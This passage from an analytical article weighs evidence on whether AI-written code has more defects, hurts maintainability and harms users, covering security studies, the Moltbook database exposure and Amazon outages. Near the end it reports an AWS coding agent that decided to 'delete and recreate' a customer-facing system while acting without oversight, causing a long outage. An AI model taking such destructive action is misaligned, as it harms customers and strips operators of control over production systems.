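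In Luu's experience, people who care about testing find the tests that models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. He quotes compiler engineer Em Chu, who describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". As of June 2026, asking a model to write a fuzzer usually turned up real bugs within minutes, but these fuzzers missed basic cases that a hasty human would have covered. Luu had not managed to build a loop of agents that improved software quality without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or problems reported after a gradual release. At his current employer, people still review every fix from his system, which turns support tickets into code changes.

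Brown and Luu agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Luu runs into more bugs than he did a decade ago, and Brown says software has been getting worse. Neither takes an agent's report of success as proof, and both care more about whether the whole system works than about its individual parts. Both leave it to people to decide what "working" means. Brown recommended an article in *MIT Technology Review* on how AI makes developers' judgement more important, calling it probably the closest he had seen to his own view.

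Brown and Luu disagree about whether anybody has to understand the code itself. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, whatever the tests do not check "will rapidly degrade". Tests can check behaviour, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a person will be able to follow the code next year. Luu's method does not refute this part of Brown's argument. Whether people can follow the code would matter less if agents came to do all the maintenance too.

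### Who answers for the code

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, says that its maintainers stand behind all the code they accept into the project. This rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and it puts the responsibility on people who can reject it. It would be compatible with Luu's method, since a team can stand behind code because it has tested it extremely well.

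The head of Codex at OpenAI has said that human engineers remain responsible for critical systems. This commitment is narrower, comes from a company that sells a coding agent, and doesn't specify which systems are critical or who decides. Few people would consider a web shop's order page critical, but a flaw in one can expose strangers' home addresses to anyone who changes a number.

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. Brown called one of his 2025 videos "AI as a Blame Deflector Shield", and a human reviewer can deflect blame too. The reviewer who had one morning for ten hours of reading approved the new checkout, so her name is on the record when the checkout leaks data, though the people who set her schedule had more influence over the outcome. Naming a responsible engineer improves the code only if that engineer can refuse or delay a change without being punished.

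Brown does not trust companies to judge themselves either. In February 2025 he criticised the US government for disbanding the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been looking into the Salt Typhoon attacks on American telecoms companies. That left the network equipment maker Cisco to report on attacks that involved its own products. Cisco said it had found no new vulnerabilities in them. Brown credited Cisco for publishing anything, but pointed out that it had an interest in not finding, or not announcing, its own mistakes.

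## 2025 and 2026: what studies and incidents show about the warnings

Brown's warnings contain three testable claims: AI-written code has more defects and vulnerabilities than comparable human-written code, it makes projects harder to maintain, and its faults reach users when checking is weak.

In January 2026 DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published a study that bears on all three. Its researchers vibe-coded more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, including security vulnerabilities and repeated code. In one example, a shop is supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item over $40, so a customer who buys two $30 items gets no discount instead of saving $6. In a journal app, when a request for an AI summary fails, the agent's code records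 the error where only a developer would look, and the user keeps seeing "Generating…".

An order page written by a human developer can also expose strangers' addresses without anyone noticing, so DAPLab distinguishes too sharply between these silent bugs and traditional ones, which it calls visible. The study is a useful catalogue of what goes wrong when nobody reads the code, but it has no human baseline, so it can't show that people would have done better.

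### Defects and vulnerabilities compared with human code

AI models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases in Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). This is the most widely repeated figure on the security of AI-written code. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 pieces of code to complete, then checked the results with its own static analysis, which inspects code without running it.

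Veracode chose only tasks with a known potential for vulnerabilities, so the 45% figure does not measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Nobody reviewed the answers, and no human developers attempted the same tasks.

A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* put the figure at 44%. The best model, GPT-5.5, avoided the vulnerability 68% of the time. Models passed 83% of tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field, but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. Veracode gives an average pass rate of 56% for all models, but 51% for coding-specialised models and 52% for general-purpose ones. The overall average should lie between the other two unless the averages cover different sets of models. This discrepancy makes it less certain that security has barely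 changed since 2025.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, provide the human comparison that Veracode lacks. They collected 787,562 functions (self-contained blocks of code) from public projects and gave the programmer's own description of each one to three AI models, which wrote their own versions. Static analysis then flagged possible vulnerabilities in this share of the functions:

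| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Brown's claim holds up in Java, and for two of the three models in Python. In C, human-written code had the most high-severity findings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models, largely because humans wrote more code that can overrun its allotted memory. Qwen's figure in C is low partly because 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, and the scanner can't find vulnerabilities in those.

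The AI functions were also about half as long. In C, the models averaged 22% fewer findings than the humans, but about 1.8 times as many per line. Which measure is fairer depends on whether the shorter functions are complete. Improta and colleagues suspect they often leave out error handling and unusual cases.

The evidence for the claim is weaker for ordinary defects. Static analysis flagged 55% of the human Python functions and 39% of those by OpenAI's model. Only Qwen's code had more total defects than the human code in Python, and only DeepSeek's did in Java, so the counts don't support Improta and colleagues' conclusion that AI code had substantially more defects in both languages. Many of the human "defects" were deliberate breaches of a naming convention.

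The AI functions came straight from the models, while the human ones came from published projects whose developers had had a chance to correct them. This makes the comparison unfair to the models, but it is close to what Brown warns about, unchecked output entering a real project. The models in that comparison are now old. In a small test of a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, the scanner flagged security problems on about a third of 600 tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks that were prone to problems.

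Scanners can only flag suspicious patterns. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for faults that somebody had to fix. They took merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted, and searched the 30 days after each merge for a fix to the same files. Two people labelled a sample of the pairs of earlier and later changes, and an AI model classified the rest. When the model classified a later change as a repair of the earlier one, a human checker agreed 90% of the time.

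Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed such a fix, against 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes, a real difference but not a large one. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

All these changes had passed the checks their projects required, but those checks were often light. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. The agents and humans may also have worked on different kinds of tasks, and the changes date from the first half of 2025. Still, this is probably the best evidence for Brown's claim about defects, because it compares agents and humans in the same projects and counts repairs instead of warnings.

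### Maintainability with and without a person in charge

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the best experiment on maintainability, found no harm from AI assistance. It recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned that code to new participants, who extended it without AI. The new participants took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used an assistant.

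The experiment tests for the later work that today's code causes for somebody else, which Brown's efficiency formula is meant to capture. But it took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a developer directed all the AI-assisted work. It is evidence against rejecting AI coding altogether, which Brown doesn't propose, and much weaker evidence about code that nobody has read. The lead author works for CodeScene, and the study measured code quality with CodeScene's own metric, although the completion times don't depend on it.

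Results from ordinary projects are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It compared how much each group changed after the adoption date, so that trends affecting both groups would cancel out.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this increase disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed up. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance, so the result is inconclusive, although this was a better-controlled test of duplication than GitClear's long-term trends.

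Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects growing. Once He and colleagues adjusted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. They didn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code, but at least a quarter of the projects had at most one contributor, so independent review must often have been impossible.

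In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems over time. They ran static analysis before and after 302,600 commits from 6,299 public projects, all with records naming an AI tool. These commits introduced 432,748 "code smells", minor signs of poor structure such as unused variables, and removed slightly more, 439,817. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

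The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the problems introduced. The share was nearly the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, which would suggest that developers fix most problems early and never get to the rest. Liu and colleagues did not follow human commits in the same way, so it isn't clear whether 22.7% is bad. They also count a problem as removed if the code containing it disappears, so their figures don't distinguish rewrites from repairs.

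The worst results come from agents that build on their own work with no person involved. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on 36 problems whose requirements grow in stages, so the agent must keep extending its earlier code. None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the stages. In about three quarters of the runs, the code became more repetitive and its complexity more concentrated. Asking for good quality at the start initially reduced these faults by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated just as fast as without the request.

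The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 human-written Python projects, though this comparison is loose because it sets benchmark exercises against established projects. The deterioration within each run is stronger evidence because it is measured against the agent's own earlier code. Brown's warning about maintenance therefore looks much better supported for unsupervised agents than for developers who use an assistant and read what it writes.

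### Moltbook and the Amazon outages

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the clearest case of a fault reaching users, and Brown discussed it in early 2026. Its founder announced he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code the site sends to every browser.

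According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the mistake was leaving the database without rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. The database service, Supabase, designs keys like this one to be public, and they are safe if those rules are in place. Without them, anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 e-mail addresses, and private messages, some of which contained passwords to other services. They could also edit any post. Moltbook's team closed the last hole just under three hours after Wiz reported the first.

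The missing rules are the documented cause, and blaming vibe coding for them is a plausible inference. Wiz does not show whether the AI left the rules out by itself or what the founder had asked for, and human developers leave databases open too. Wiz also sells security products. But a single request to the database from somebody without an account would have revealed the problem, so Moltbook is good evidence of weak checking, whoever made the mistake.

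The Amazon outages of March 2026 are much weaker evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the retail site had four serious incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. The *Financial Times* also reported that somebody deleted a reference to AI before engineers met to discuss the outages.

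Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It says an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than it should have. The company also denies the rule in the Ars Technica headline, saying that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

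The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because "AI-assisted changes" can include a change that a person made on an AI's advice. Neither establishes that AI-written code caused the shop's outage. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocked Amazon's explanation as "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". The criticism is fair but adds no evidence about the cause. By Amazon's account, somebody acted on unchecked AI output and the safeguards failed. That resembles Brown's warning, but it isn't an example of bad AI-written code.

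The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by letting the company's AI agent Kiro act without oversight. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause trouble with any tool, and says that the outage was small and brought no customer inquiries. Even so, Amazon says that it then made peer review mandatory for access to production.

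### AI that finds and prevents faults

In February 2025 Brown had not yet heard of a language model that was very good at debugging. A year later he cited Anthropic's report that its model Claude had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. His general argument for checking code still holds, but a person no longer has to do the checking.

A machine-checked proof is a stricter check than a review or a test. It starts from an exact statement, such as that a program never touches memory it shouldn't. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a separate program accepts it only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter much who wrote it. The proof covers every input that the statement mentions, including any fatal input that a fuzzer may miss. Such proofs have taken a huge amount of work, with about 20 person-years needed to verify the core of one operating system, seL4.

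A proof covers only what its statement mentions. If the statement is limited to inputs up to a set size, the proof doesn't cover larger ones. A web shop could be proven memory-safe and still show customers each other's addresses. To rule that out with a proof, somebody first has to write down who may see which order, as with Luu's randomized tests.

Acceptance rates in real projects are a poor guide to whether a maintainer would want the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents. Projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from GitHub Copilot. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged, for humans and agents alike. A merge may therefore reflect trust in the submitter as much as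 the quality of the change.

Vulnerabilities that AI finds in code written before AI coding tools existed are human mistakes. They support Brown's view that software was in poor shape before AI, and they are evidence against treating human code as a safe baseline. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a website until its operator installs a fix, and attackers can use AI to study that same fix.

### Fault rate and volume

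Suppose that AI models keep improving and their code comes to have fewer faults per line than human code. The total number of faults can still rise, because it is the rate multiplied by the amount of code. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers, for a team whose reviewers have time to read 100,000 lines a year and catch half the faults in what they read:

| | Before agents | With agents |
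|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 2 | 1 |
| Faults written | 200 | 400 |
| Lines reviewed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Faults caught | 100 | 50 |
| Faults released | 100 | 350 |

The agents' code has half as many faults per line, but the team produces four times as much code, so it writes twice as many faults. Because the reviewers now read only a quarter of the code, the team releases three and a half times as many faults as before. Even if the fault rate fell to 0.5, so that the team wrote 200 faults as before, the reviewers would catch only 25 and the team would release 175.

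Some of the data fit this pattern. In the Cursor study, warnings rose mostly because the projects grew. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) covers 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents' fixes had more problems than others', but these differences largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the amount of code changed.

The example assumes that the extra code is unreviewed and that every fault does the same harm. But customers may accept some more bugs if the additional 300,000 lines are useful, and most of the bugs don't matter if those lines are prototypes that the team throws away. The team could also check more of the code. To release only 100 faults again, it would have to catch 300 of the 400, or 75%, across all the code, including the part its reviewers don't have time to read. Fuzzers, proofs and AI reviewers could help because they are less limited by people's working hours.
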